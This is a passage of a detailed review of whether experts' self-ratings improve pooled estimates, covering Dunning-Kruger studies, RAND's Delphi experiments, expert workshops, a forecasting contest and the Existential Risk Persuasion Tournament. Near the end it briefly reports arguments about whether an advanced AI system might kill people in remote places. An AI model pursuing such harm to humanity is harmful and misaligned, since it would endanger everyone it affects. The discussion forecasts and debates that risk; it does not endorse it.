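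Experts can look much better calibrated than non-experts and still be just as sure of their mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert answers 80% of the questions correctly and a non-expert 50%, and that both are 90% confident when right and 75% confident when wrong. The expert's average confidence is then 87%, only 7 points above the share of correct answers, while the non-expert's is 82.5%, which is 32.5 points too high. But an organiser who weights answers by confidence would be no better at spotting the expert's wrong answers than the non-expert's, because confidence drops by the same amount for both when they are wrong.

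The two kinds of rating can also differ in how well they predict a score. After the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked the same 84 students to estimate how many items they had answered correctly, estimate how their score would rank among their classmates', and rate their general grammar ability. The first estimate had a correlation of 0.54 with their actual score, compared with 0.19 for the second and 0.14 for the ability rating. Students can estimate their number of correct answers by looking back over the test. Estimating their rank also requires knowing how others did, and rating their ability depends on what they think grammar ability consists of. The first estimate does not always have such a large advantage, since in the logical reasoning study none of the three correlations was above 0.19.

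Self-rated experts seem to handle probabilities a little more consistently. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe three tests in which people answered questions about soccer and statistics. In two of them, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable than their peers gave slightly more coherent probabilities, meaning that their figures more closely followed rules such as adding up to 100%. Wright and colleagues saw a similar advantage among self-rated snooker experts. But they found no relation between how coherent people were and how well calibrated they were. An engineer who gives a dam a 30% chance of failing and a 70% chance of holding is coherent, even if the true chance of failure is 1%.

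### Seniority, gender and culture

If some kinds of people habitually rate themselves higher, weighting by self-rated expertise gives their estimates more weight even when they know no more than the others.

Seniority seems to have a small effect on how people rate themselves. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) held six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Each person rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the topic. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues rated them, and the gap was smaller for older, more experienced and better-credentialed people. If estimates were weighted by self-rating, junior members would therefore lose a little weight through modesty. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings otherwise agreed closely,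 with a correlation of 0.85, even when people knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. That agreement shows that people share an idea of what an expert looks like, but not that they can tell who will be accurate.

The evidence on gender is mixed. Gender made no difference to any result in Kruger and Dunning's four studies. But in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion* (2022), Christine Exley and Judd Kessler found a large gap after a maths and science test. Asked how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, that they had done well, men averaged 61 and women 46, although the women had done about as well. The two results are compatible if the gap depends on the subject or the wording of the question. Kruger and Dunning asked for a percentile rank, which leaves less room for interpretation than "I did well". Neither paper involved a panel of risk experts.

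Culture may also affect self-ratings. Wikipedia's *Dunning–Kruger effect* lists cross-cultural comparisons among the challenges to the effect, and students at one American university are weak evidence of how people elsewhere rate themselves. An international panel could include people who judge their own expertise in quite different ways.

How much such habits matter depends on how the ratings are used. Suppose ten engineers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, but the five senior ones rate themselves 4 and the five junior ones rate themselves 3. Weighting by self-rating gives the senior engineers 57% of the total weight and raises the variance of the pooled error by only 2% compared with equal weighting. Excluding everyone rated below 4 removes all the junior engineers and doubles the variance.

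When every expert rates many questions, organisers can correct for experts' habits of rating themselves high or low by subtracting each person's average rating from their individual ratings. A modest engineer who gives herself a 3 on seepage and a 1 on everything else would then stand out on seepage. But the correction also removes real differences in overall knowledge, so an expert on every question would look the same as a novice on every question.

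### Questions and feedback that help

Some ways of asking do better than others. Zell and Krizan compared correlations across the meta-analyses that had separated the relevant conditions:

| Condition with the higher correlation | Condition with the lower correlation | Meta-analyses on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a specific skill: 0.28 | Rating of overall ability: 0.18 | 7 |
| Rating after the test: 0.29 | Rating before the test: 0.27 | 4 |
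| Objectively scored test: 0.30 | Performance judged by others: 0.22 | 4 |
| Familiar task: 0.32 | Unfamiliar task: 0.26 | 2 |
| Simple task: 0.32 | Highly complex task: 0.20 | 2 |

They did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the last two rows rest on very few meta-analyses. The first row is the most useful to organisers because they control the wording. Asking people to rate their knowledge of seepage under earth dams, rather than of "dam safety", should give more accurate self-ratings, though the gain is modest. By the formula above, the chance that the person who gives the higher self-rating in a pair is also the more able rises from 56% to 59%.

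Another option is to ask people to compare themselves with a named group, such as other dam engineers. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011), a meta-analysis of 154 results on self-estimated intelligence, found that comparative ratings predicted test scores better than ratings with no reference point. Zell and Krizan consider the wider evidence mixed, since people often ignore the comparison group.

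Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters and had each one grade five classmates' tests. The top students realised that others had done worse than they had assumed, and raised their estimates of their own rank, which had been too low. The bottom students were worse at grading and did not lower their estimates, which had been too high. Feedback in a Delphi study might similarly make the best-informed experts more confident while teaching the least informed little about their own limits.

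The most promising remedy is repeated feedback on outcomes. Zell and Krizan suggest that language learners judge themselves well because they constantly find out whether others understand them, while people rarely learn whether they have read a facial expression correctly. Wright and colleagues recount that American weather forecasters get detailed feedback on their probability forecasts and produce good ones. But feedback works only if people pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet they were no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they have no reason to keep track.

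Feedback can also mislead when people act on their own forecasts. Wright and colleagues give the example of a busy waiter who expects some customers to tip badly, serves them badly, and gets the small tips he predicted. Similarly, if an engineer warns that a dam is likely to fail and the owner repairs it, the dam's survival does not show whether the warning was right. And because dams rarely fail, an engineer can work for decades without learning how good her estimates are.

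## Laboratory experiments on self-rated panels

Even if self-ratings are only weakly linked to performance, they could still be useful to a panel, because averaging over several people removes some of the noise. Researchers at RAND tested this in the 1960s while developing the Delphi method. They hoped that a panel's average self-rating on a question would predict how accurate its estimate was, so that organisers would know which answers to trust. They also hoped that individual self-ratings would identify the more accurate members, so that organisers could weight or filter the panel. The average ratings predicted accuracy fairly well, but the evidence that individual ratings identify the more accurate members is weak and contradictory.

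### RAND's early trials

In a 1964 experiment by Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, RAND staff estimated twenty quantities that an almanac could confirm, and the researchers computed a consensus from how competent people said they were. As Dalkey describes it, 23 people saw feedback between rounds and a control group of 11 did not. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explains how the researchers measured accuracy. If *m* is the group's median and *T* is the true value, the error on a question is

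$$E = \left|\ln\frac{m}{T}\right|$$

An exact answer scores 0, and an answer that is double or half the true value scores 0.69. By this measure, the group that saw feedback was no more accurate than the control group after two rounds.

The next trial used people who knew the subject. In November 1965, twenty members of the business faculty at the University of California, Los Angeles forecast ten economic indices for the last quarter of that year and for the whole of 1966. They also ranked their own competence to forecast each index (Helmer, 1967, *Analysis of the Future*). For each index, the organisers then took the median forecast of only those who had ranked themselves most competent. This median was closer to the actual figure than the full panel's median in about 13 of the 20 cases.

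Helmer found this promising, but a fair coin lands heads at least 13 times in 20 about 13% of the time. The twenty forecasts were also not independent, since someone who misjudged an index for one quarter would probably misjudge it for the following year. The design does have an advantage over ordinary ratings. People who rank topics against each other cannot claim to be best at everything, so the selection depends less on how highly they think of themselves.

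By 1967, RAND had tried several kinds of self-rating. Dalkey reported that the ratings generally did not correlate significantly with individual performance, but that a subgroup of more confident people usually did slightly better than the whole group. These findings are compatible if the true correlation is weak. If it were 0.29, the average in Zell and Krizan's review, about three in four studies of 23 people would not find a significant correlation at the usual 5% level.

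The slight advantage of the confident subgroups also depended on how the researchers chose them. Dalkey singles out one thorough study, Robert Campbell's 1966 dissertation, in which business students forecast 16 economic series. Campbell obtained an improvement only when he combined two self-ratings, a ranking of the questions and an absolute estimate of confidence. When researchers can try several selection rules on the same data, one rule may succeed by chance.

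### Almanac questions

In 1968, RAND paid students, mostly from UCLA, to answer questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Dalkey reports on 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, who gave a total of about 13,000 answers. In several experiments, participants rated their answers from 1 to 5 for confidence or competence.

Dalkey expected the people with high self-ratings to form a more accurate subgroup than the whole panel, but none of the experiments confirmed this. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy also varied widely between groups, from 0.07 to 0.65. But if each correlation came from about 15 people, chance alone could produce a range that wide around a single true value of 0.35. The results are therefore consistent with a modest link between self-ratings and accuracy, though one too weak to make the subgroups more accurate than the whole panel.

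The group's average self-rating was much more informative. Questions with higher average ratings tended to have smaller errors. Dalkey also found smaller errors when people's answers were closer together, and he combined this spread with the average rating. The table converts his average errors into factors, so 2.0 means the median was typically double or half the true value. The spread is the standard deviation of the answers on a logarithmic scale.

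| Group's average self-rating | Spread of 0.5 to 1 | Spread of 1 to 1.5 | Spread above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 or more | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

When the answers were fairly close together, the error fell steadily as the average self-rating rose. But on the few questions where people rated themselves 3 or more and the answers still varied widely, the median was off by a factor of nearly 5. Dalkey attributes this exception to the small number of cases. It may well be chance, but a panel of confident specialists who disagree strongly would fall into the same category.

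### Why averages worked better than individual ratings

A group's average self-rating can be informative even when individual ratings are not, because the average is used to compare questions rather than people. It shows which of twenty questions the group finds easier, but organisers who select individuals need to know which of fifteen people are better at answering the same question.

Dalkey's data show how much averaging helps. When two separate groups rated themselves on the same twenty questions, their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.81. The correlation *R* between the averages of two groups of *n* people depends on the correlation *r* between two individuals:

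$$R = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With 15 people in each group, an *R* of 0.81 implies an *r* of only 0.22. One person's ratings are therefore a poor guide to which questions others will find easy, because they also reflect that person's knowledge, habits and passing doubts. Most of these individual differences cancel out across 15 people, leaving the difficulty of the question.

The students also differed less in ability than their scores suggested. Dalkey reassigned the answers among them at random and got a spread of scores much like the real one. He concluded that some people were better estimators, but that chance largely hid the differences. Field of study was also a poor predictor of ability. He had expected science students to do better than humanities students, but the humanities students did better.

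Using only a subgroup also loses some of the accuracy gained by combining many estimates. If errors are independent, a subgroup half the size of the panel needs half the average error variance to match the panel's accuracy. In Dalkey's data, accuracy was still improving with group size at 29 members, the largest size he tried. The medians were also further from the truth than random error would explain, but a subgroup reduces this shared bias only if its members have less of it.

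People who kept their first estimate after seeing the group's median had been more accurate in the first round than those who changed it. They had also tended to start near the median, so they may have had less reason to move. By the second round, the whole group's average was usually closer to the truth than theirs. Dalkey suspected that less informed members still contributed useful bits of knowledge, and he thought including them did little harm.

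### The second attempt at choosing subgroups

Dalkey, Brown and Samuel Cochran studied the choice of subgroups again later in 1969, in RAND's *The Delphi Method, III*. RAND's almanac experiments that year involved 16 groups and 160 questions.

*Group Judgment Technology*, the plan for a later project that Dalkey led, is more optimistic about self-ratings than his report on the 1968 experiments. It describes the correlation between self-rated competence and accuracy as small but statistically significant. It also lists choosing subgroups by self-rating among the changes that improve estimates much more than replacing discussion with anonymous feedback does. But it calls the advantage of anonymous feedback slight, so even a much larger improvement could be modest.

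The effects of other changes are easier to judge. The students tended to guess too low, so the same plan included a proposal to use the 63rd percentile of their answers instead of the median, which reduced the average error by about 30%. In another set of groups, the organisers gave people an extra fact before the second round. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, report that these groups' average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81, or 37%, compared with 5% in the control groups, which saw only the usual feedback. Unlike a bias correction, giving a panel more facts does not require a record of its past accuracy. For the five dam engineers, this would mean showing everyone the inspection report on seepage instead of giving more weight to the one who has read it.

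### Short-range predictions

Dalkey and Brown tested whether the results from almanac questions, whose answers are already known, also held for forecasts. In May 1969 they recruited 151 UCLA students and divided them into eight groups of about 20. Each group made 20 forecasts, from a few weeks to about six months ahead. The students predicted, for example, how many planes hijackers would divert to Cuba that summer and how long the first American to leave the lunar module would spend on the moon. They rated themselves on each question before answering it. Of the 40 questions in the two sets, 32 eventually had a usable answer.

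| Correlation | Almanac questions | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating with error | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| Spread of answers with error | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Both together with error | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The negative correlations mean that errors were smaller on questions where people rated themselves higher. Dalkey and Brown describe the correlations for predictions as significantly higher, but this is doubtful for the self-ratings, because a difference between −0.46 and −0.60 could easily arise by chance if we count each question once. The similarity between the two matters more because it suggests that average self-ratings are about as useful for near-term forecasts as for almanac questions.

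The average self-rating also gives much of the same warning of error as the spread of answers, which organisers can calculate from the estimates alone. On the predictions, the spread accounts for 40% of the variation in error (the squared correlation), and adding the self-ratings raises this to 45%. On the almanac questions, the share rises from 15% to 24%.

The spread of answers is a better warning of error before feedback than after it. On 29 of the 32 predictions, feedback narrowed the spread more than it reduced the median's error. A panel that has been through several rounds can therefore look more reliable than it is. Organisers who use the spread to judge how far to trust an answer should take it from the first round.

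### Later experiments and Rowe and Wright's review

Marketing researchers got conflicting results when they tried to use self-ratings to pick the better members of a panel. Roger Best (1974) found that people who rated their own expertise higher gave more accurate estimates. Jean-Claude Larréché and Reza Moinpour (1983) found that averaging only the experts' estimates improved accuracy when an external measure identified the experts, but that people's confidence in themselves was not a valid substitute for that measure.

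Two other experiments, described in Rowe and Wright's review, show that knowledge can matter in a Delphi study. In 1971, Marvin Jolson and Gerald Rossow gave almanac questions to panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. In 1983, Walter Riggs asked students to forecast the winning margins of college football games, and Delphi improved the forecasts more for a game the students knew more about. Both experiments compared familiar subjects with less familiar ones, so they support choosing a panel that knows the topic, but they do not show that a panel can tell which of its members knows the most.

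This fits Rowe and Wright's preference for choosing the panel carefully and then weighting its members equally. If a few extreme answers might distort the average, they suggest using a median or an average that excludes the extremes, rather than unequal weights. They present this advice as their interpretation of a scattered literature in which few experiments varied one feature of Delphi at a time. They expect that better-controlled research may overturn parts of the advice.

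### Taking the more confident person's answer

The psychologist Asher Koriat tested a more extreme form of self-weighting in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012). People answered two-choice questions alone and stated how confident they were. Koriat then paired them on paper, without letting them talk, and took the answer of each pair's more confident member. Overall, these answers were more accurate than those of the better member. But on questions that most people got wrong, they were less accurate than individuals' own answers.

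To see why, suppose that each member of a pair answers correctly with probability *p*. When they disagree, the correct member is the more confident one with probability *c*. The rule gives the right answer if both are correct, or if they disagree and the correct one is more confident:

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,c$$

If *p* and *c* are both 70%, the pair is right 78% of the time, 8 points better than one person. But Koriat found that people tend to be more confident when they give the popular answer, whether or not it is right. On a misleading question, such as whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, most people may choose the wrong answer and feel surer of it than the minority who answer correctly. If *p* and *c* are both 30% on such a question, the pair is right only 22% of the time, 8 points worse than one person.

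The rule therefore works only when most people are right, and confidence ratings cannot show whether they are. Adding people does not help, because the most confident person in a large group is even more likely to hold the popular view. In the dam example, most of the engineers might have learned the same mistaken assumption in training. Those who relied on it would feel sure of their estimates, while an engineer who had begun to doubt it might report low confidence.

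### Sackman's critique of Delphi

Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, attacked the whole method in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the usual practice with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He objected to vague questions, hasty answers and unsystematic ways of choosing experts. He argued that feedback could produce agreement through suggestion, and that the prestige of the word "expert" made the results look more solid than they were. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically sound.

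Sackman cited considerable evidence that the opinions of experts and laymen are often indistinguishable. Where that is true, weighting by expertise gains nothing, even if the self-ratings are accurate. He also argued that Delphi forecasts remain suspect until someone checks them against independent outcomes. The same objection applies to any weights that organisers give the forecasts.

Helmer angrily called the report vituperative. Other defenders replied in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that this did not discredit the method. The policy analyst Joseph Coates thought Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi is meant to draw out considered judgement on problems that have no adequate model, not to produce scientific data.

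Coates's defence works best when Delphi is used to list considerations or clarify a disagreement. It does not help someone who wants to report a 15% chance that a dam will fail, since that estimate can be more or less accurate. Sackman acknowledged that he had not read all the applied studies or systematically compared Delphi with rival techniques, and he described the unreliability of most Delphi results as suggested but not proven. The comparisons that Rowe and Wright later collected mostly favour Delphi over simple averaging and ordinary meetings, which weakens his case for abandoning it, but they do not address his complaint about forecasts that nobody can check.

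### From students and almanacs to rare disasters

The RAND experiments resemble expert elicitation in some ways. Dalkey chose almanac questions because the students did not know the answers but could estimate them from related facts they did know. An engineer who has never seen a particular type of dam fail also has to reason from related facts. The prediction experiment strengthens the comparison because the average error was about the same for future quantities as for known ones. But Dalkey warned against applying the results to experts without care. In one experiment, students were most accurate when they had about thirty seconds to answer, a time limit that would be unsuitable for an engineer assessing a dam.

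Testing students on almanac questions could understate or overstate how well self-ratings work. It could understate this because students know similarly little about telephones in Africa, so there may be few real experts among them to identify. Members of a panel that mixes seepage specialists with general engineers might differ more in expertise, and they may know who the specialists are. The tests could overstate how well self-ratings work because almanac questions range from easy to nearly impossible, so average self-ratings can easily separate the easy questions from the hard ones. If a panel considers ten unprecedented disasters, all ten may be so hard that differences in the ratings mainly reflect how often members have read about each one.

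Averaging may also cancel less of the error in real experts' estimates. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed experts' estimates of quantities whose true values later became known. The percentage errors were so uneven that a few enormous ones could dominate an average, making it converge slowly or not at all as more experts were added. RAND's use of medians and logarithms limits the influence of such errors.

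The type of answer differs too, because the students estimated quantities and risk experts estimate probabilities. RAND could measure how far off each student's estimate was, but a single yes-or-no outcome doesn't show how far off a probability was. Practice with almanac questions might teach people to judge sizes without teaching them to distinguish between small probabilities.

People also don't become experts on an almanac question, such as the number of telephones in Africa, because of what they believe the answer is. The RAND experiments therefore could not detect how a panel's estimate shifts when worried people are more likely to claim expertise. The experiments support reporting a panel's average self-rating beside its estimate on each question, at least for quantities and near-term forecasts, but they offer much less support for using self-ratings to decide whose estimate of a rare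 disaster counts.

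## Experts and forecasters tested on checkable questions

After RAND's experiments with students, other researchers tested people who had better grounds for calling themselves experts, asking them about facts from their own field or about future events. Some of these studies recorded self-ratings, but the largest one on catastrophic risk identified its experts in another way, so it provides less evidence about self-ratings but more about whether expertise helps at all.

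### Life scientists rated by themselves and their colleagues

Burgman and colleagues tested the common belief that experienced and well-regarded experts give better answers. In 2010, they held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, where 123 specialists rated themselves and each other before answering any questions. The researchers used each expert's average rating from the others as a measure of status.

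The participants then answered 5 to 10 factual questions about their field. The correct answers came from sources such as regulatory databases and experiments awaiting publication. For each question, they privately wrote down the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. After seeing everyone's ranges and discussing the differences, they answered again in private. The researchers scored the best guesses by their distance from the truth, on a scale that kept one extreme answer from dominating the result.

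Status depended mostly on seniority. Its correlation with years of experience was between 0.49 and 0.84, and was statistically significant in every workshop. Its correlations with number of publications (−0.12 to 0.59) and with qualifications (0.02 to 0.56) were each significant in only two workshops.

The table shows how well status predicted accuracy. A positive correlation means that the more highly rated experts were closer to the truth.

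| Workshop | Experts compared | Questions | Status and accuracy before discussion | Status and accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
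| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. But each workshop, like RAND's early trials, was so small that a modest link could go undetected. The average correlation across the six workshops, weighted by size, is 0.18 both before and after discussion, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.37. That interval includes the 0.29 that Zell and Krizan found for self-rated ability in general. The workshops therefore rule out only a strong link between status and accuracy.

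A weak link between status and accuracy would not help organisers much. At a correlation of 0.18, about 56% of experts with above-average status would also be more accurate than average, too few to justify even the least unequal weights in the earlier example.

The result for self-ratings is indirect, because Burgman and colleagues compared accuracy only with the ratings experts received from others. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with self-ratings and 0.18 with accuracy. If self-ratings predict accuracy only through what they share with others' ratings, their correlation with accuracy would be about 0.85 × 0.18 = 0.15. But people may know things about their own knowledge that others cannot see, and the two known correlations are consistent with any correlation between self-ratings and accuracy from −0.37 to 0.67.

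### What discussion changed

The experts' average accuracy improved substantially after discussion in all six workshops. Burgman and colleagues credit the chance to clear up the meaning of words, hear new information and question each other's reasoning. Some of the improvement might have come simply from seeing the other estimates, which lets people with extreme answers move towards the middle. In two workshops, half of the participants saw the others' estimates without discussing them. The researchers say leaving these people out made no important difference to the results, but they do not report how much each half improved.

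After discussion, the correlation between status and accuracy rose in three workshops and fell in the other three. It rose in the frog biology workshop because several of the most experienced participants improved a great deal once they had clarified the questions and considered other opinions. Weighting the first answers by status would have given those participants extra weight before they understood the questions.

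In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, the first answers of its most highly regarded member. In the workshop on risk analysis and biosecurity, the most highly regarded person was the second most accurate and did slightly better than the group's average. The comparison favours the groups because only they had discussed the questions, but it is realistic, since an organiser who just phones the leading expert also gets a first answer without discussion.

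Burgman and colleagues argue that the only way to find accurate experts is to test them. Only one of the 124 attendees refused to let the researchers use their estimates, so experts may object to testing less than organisers fear.

### Forecasters who rated themselves on every question

*Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) used much more data, from a contest in which 2,365 people forecast 166 political and economic events between September 2011 and May 2013. An American intelligence research agency funded the contest. One question was whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify the expansion of the European bailout fund before November 2011. Satopää and colleagues call the participants experts, but the organisers recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and required only a bachelor's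 degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests.

Participants could update their forecasts as often as they liked. They knew that the organisers would score them for accuracy, and the 20 best appeared on public leaderboards. They also rated their expertise on each question from 1 ("not at all expert") to 5 ("extremely expert"):

| Self-rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
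| Share of ratings | 25.3% | 30.7% | 33.6% | 8.2% | 2.1% |

Requiring a self-rating of 4 or 5 would have discarded nine answers in ten. An average of 784 people answered each question, so requiring a 5 would have left about 16 answers per question, and fewer on the less popular ones.

Satopää and colleagues used the ratings to correct forecasts for over- and underconfidence. Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are zero at 50% and grow in either direction as a forecast becomes more certain. It assumes that on any day there is a well-calibrated probability that the crowd's information would support. If *X* is the log-odds of that probability, a forecast *p* from someone in self-rating group *j* follows

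$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_j X + \text{noise}$$

The group is right on average if *b* is 1, underconfident (its forecasts are too close to 50%) if *b* is below 1, and overconfident if *b* is above 1. For example, if the right probability is 80%, which has log-odds of 1.39, a group with a *b* of 0.5 will have average log-odds of 0.69 (67%), and one with a *b* of 1.5 will have 2.08 (89%). A second equation lets *X* change from day to day as news arrives, so that the model can use older forecasts when few people have made new ones.

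To combine the forecasts, the model has to work backwards from them to *X*. Leaving aside the older forecasts and the model's starting assumptions, the best estimate is

$$\hat{X} = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,y_i}{\sum_i b_i^2}$$

where *y*ᵢ is the log-odds of person *i*'s forecast and *b*ᵢ is the value for that person's group. Suppose that someone from a group with a *b* of 0.8 says 80% and someone from a group with a *b* of 0.5 says 70%. The combined estimate is 85%, which is higher than either forecast because the model treats both people as too cautious. It also gives more weight to the group with the higher *b*, whose forecasts contain more signal relative to the noise.

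The forecasts alone cannot determine how large the *b* values are, because halving all of them and doubling *X* would fit equally well. Satopää and colleagues therefore set *b* to 1 for the middle group and estimated the others relative to it. They then used the outcomes of past questions to find the rescaling that gave the best scores, which determines how underconfident the groups are overall. The differences between groups depend on how bold their forecasts are.

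### Less underconfidence at higher self-ratings

All five groups were underconfident, and underconfidence fell as self-ratings rose. Under the model, the probability that the group with the highest self-rating was the least underconfident is nearly 100%. The probability that underconfidence fell at every step from 1 to 5 is 87%, because the model could not separate the two lowest groups. When the researchers merged those two, the probability rose to almost 100%. They suggest that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar topic, so the difference between a 1 and a 2 may carry little information.

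We would expect this trend if the ratings reflect real knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about a question should say 50% to limit the expected penalty, and should move away from 50% only as they learn more. Partly informed people will therefore be more cautious on average than someone with all the information, and the best informed will be the least cautious. The individual forecasters were well calibrated overall, so the underconfidence is in the group forecasts and may come from the averaging.

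But the trend does not show that people with higher self-ratings were individually more accurate, because the model assumes that random error is equally large in every group. If those who rated themselves 5 were bolder but also more erratic, their larger random error would not show up in *b*.

The correction is also hard to apply to rare disasters. It moves every estimate away from 50%, so it makes small probabilities smaller. If a panel put the chance of a dam failure at 5% and its members had a *b* of 0.8, the corrected estimate would be 2.5%. Satopää and colleagues could set the size of the correction because they could compare forecasts with outcomes. A panel on unprecedented disasters would have to use a correction estimated from questions about elections and stock indices.

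### What the scores can credit to self-ratings

To test the model, the researchers divided the questions into ten sets and combined the forecasts in each set using values estimated from the other nine. They calculated a Brier score (lower is better) for every day a question was open. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

| Method | Uses self-ratings | Recalibrates on past outcomes | Average score by day | Average score by question |
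|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Yes | Yes | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Simple model that treats everyone alike | No | No | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Moving average of log-odds, stretched by group | Yes | Yes | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Moving average with group weights, then recalibrated | Yes | Yes | 0.104 | 0.091 |
| Moving average with group weights | Yes | No | 0.111 | 0.102 |

The full model beats the simple one by 0.004 on the daily score and 0.007 on the by-question score. Unlike the simple model, it uses self-ratings and recalibrates its output. Recalibration could account for a gain of this size. In the last two rows, which both use weights for each self-rating group, adding recalibration improves the daily score by 0.007. The comparison lacks a version of the full model with a single *b* for everyone, rescaled on past outcomes. If that version also scored 0.096, the self-ratings would have added nothing.

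The simple model, which ignores self-ratings, also beat the moving average that weights people by them, 0.100 to 0.111. The two methods also differ in how they average forecasts and use old ones, so this does not prove that the weights did harm. However, the method may have had too little data for its group weights. The average question received about 13.5 forecasts a day, so people with a self-rating of 5 made roughly one forecast on it every three or four days. Any weight given to that group therefore rested on one or two people.

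The differences may also be partly luck. The full model's scores varied so much between questions that the standard error of its average is about 0.011, more than the gain of 0.007. Comparing the methods question by question would remove much of this noise, since all were applied to the same questions, but the paper reports no such test. The contest is therefore good evidence that people who claim more expertise make bolder forecasts, but it shows little about how much an organiser gains by using the ratings.

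### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Neither study included questions about catastrophes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, generalists who had been accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The others were experts, some on one of the threats and some on existential risk in general.

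According to a footnote quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts independently judged which tournament applicants were experts from their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Because the organisers did not use self-ratings for this, the tournament can show whether recognised expertise improves forecasts, but not whether people know how expert they are.

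Participants made their own forecasts and then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 remain. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
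|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times the superforecasters', so the combined estimate depends heavily on how the two groups are weighted. Averaging the two medians gives 7.1%. Weighting them by the number of people in each group lowers the result to 4.6%, because the organisers recruited more superforecasters than AI experts. The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and least about nuclear war. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the median was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters.

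Some of the gap could reflect who took part. Readers of the announcement quote figures from the full report that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If less worried experts were more likely to decline or drop out, those who remained would give higher risk estimates than the field as a whole. Checking people's publications does not remove this kind of selection.

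### Why few people changed their minds

The organisers paid participants to be persuasive, but the groups still disagreed widely after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no outcome will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

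Some participants gave more mundane reasons for the persistent disagreement in comments on the announcement. One said he often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. Another thought written comments were a poor medium for such complicated subjects. If they are right, the tournament is weak evidence that the disagreement would survive a better discussion, such as the face-to-face discussions Burgman and colleagues ran.

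A survey after the tournament asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2% without it. The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive, so most of the disagreement must be about what advanced AI would do. Sceptics argued, for instance, that killing people in remote places would take an AI system a lot of effort and bring it little benefit, while others replied that such a system might need to succeed only once.

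Nobody could check the long-range forecasts, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will say. Hadshar reports that people who scored well tended to give lower risk estimates. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Weighting people by this score would lower the combined estimate, but five people is a very small group, and no one knows whether people with this skill make more accurate long-range forecasts. The superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so the score may partly measure how well people know their colleagues.

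### Checking the short-run forecasts

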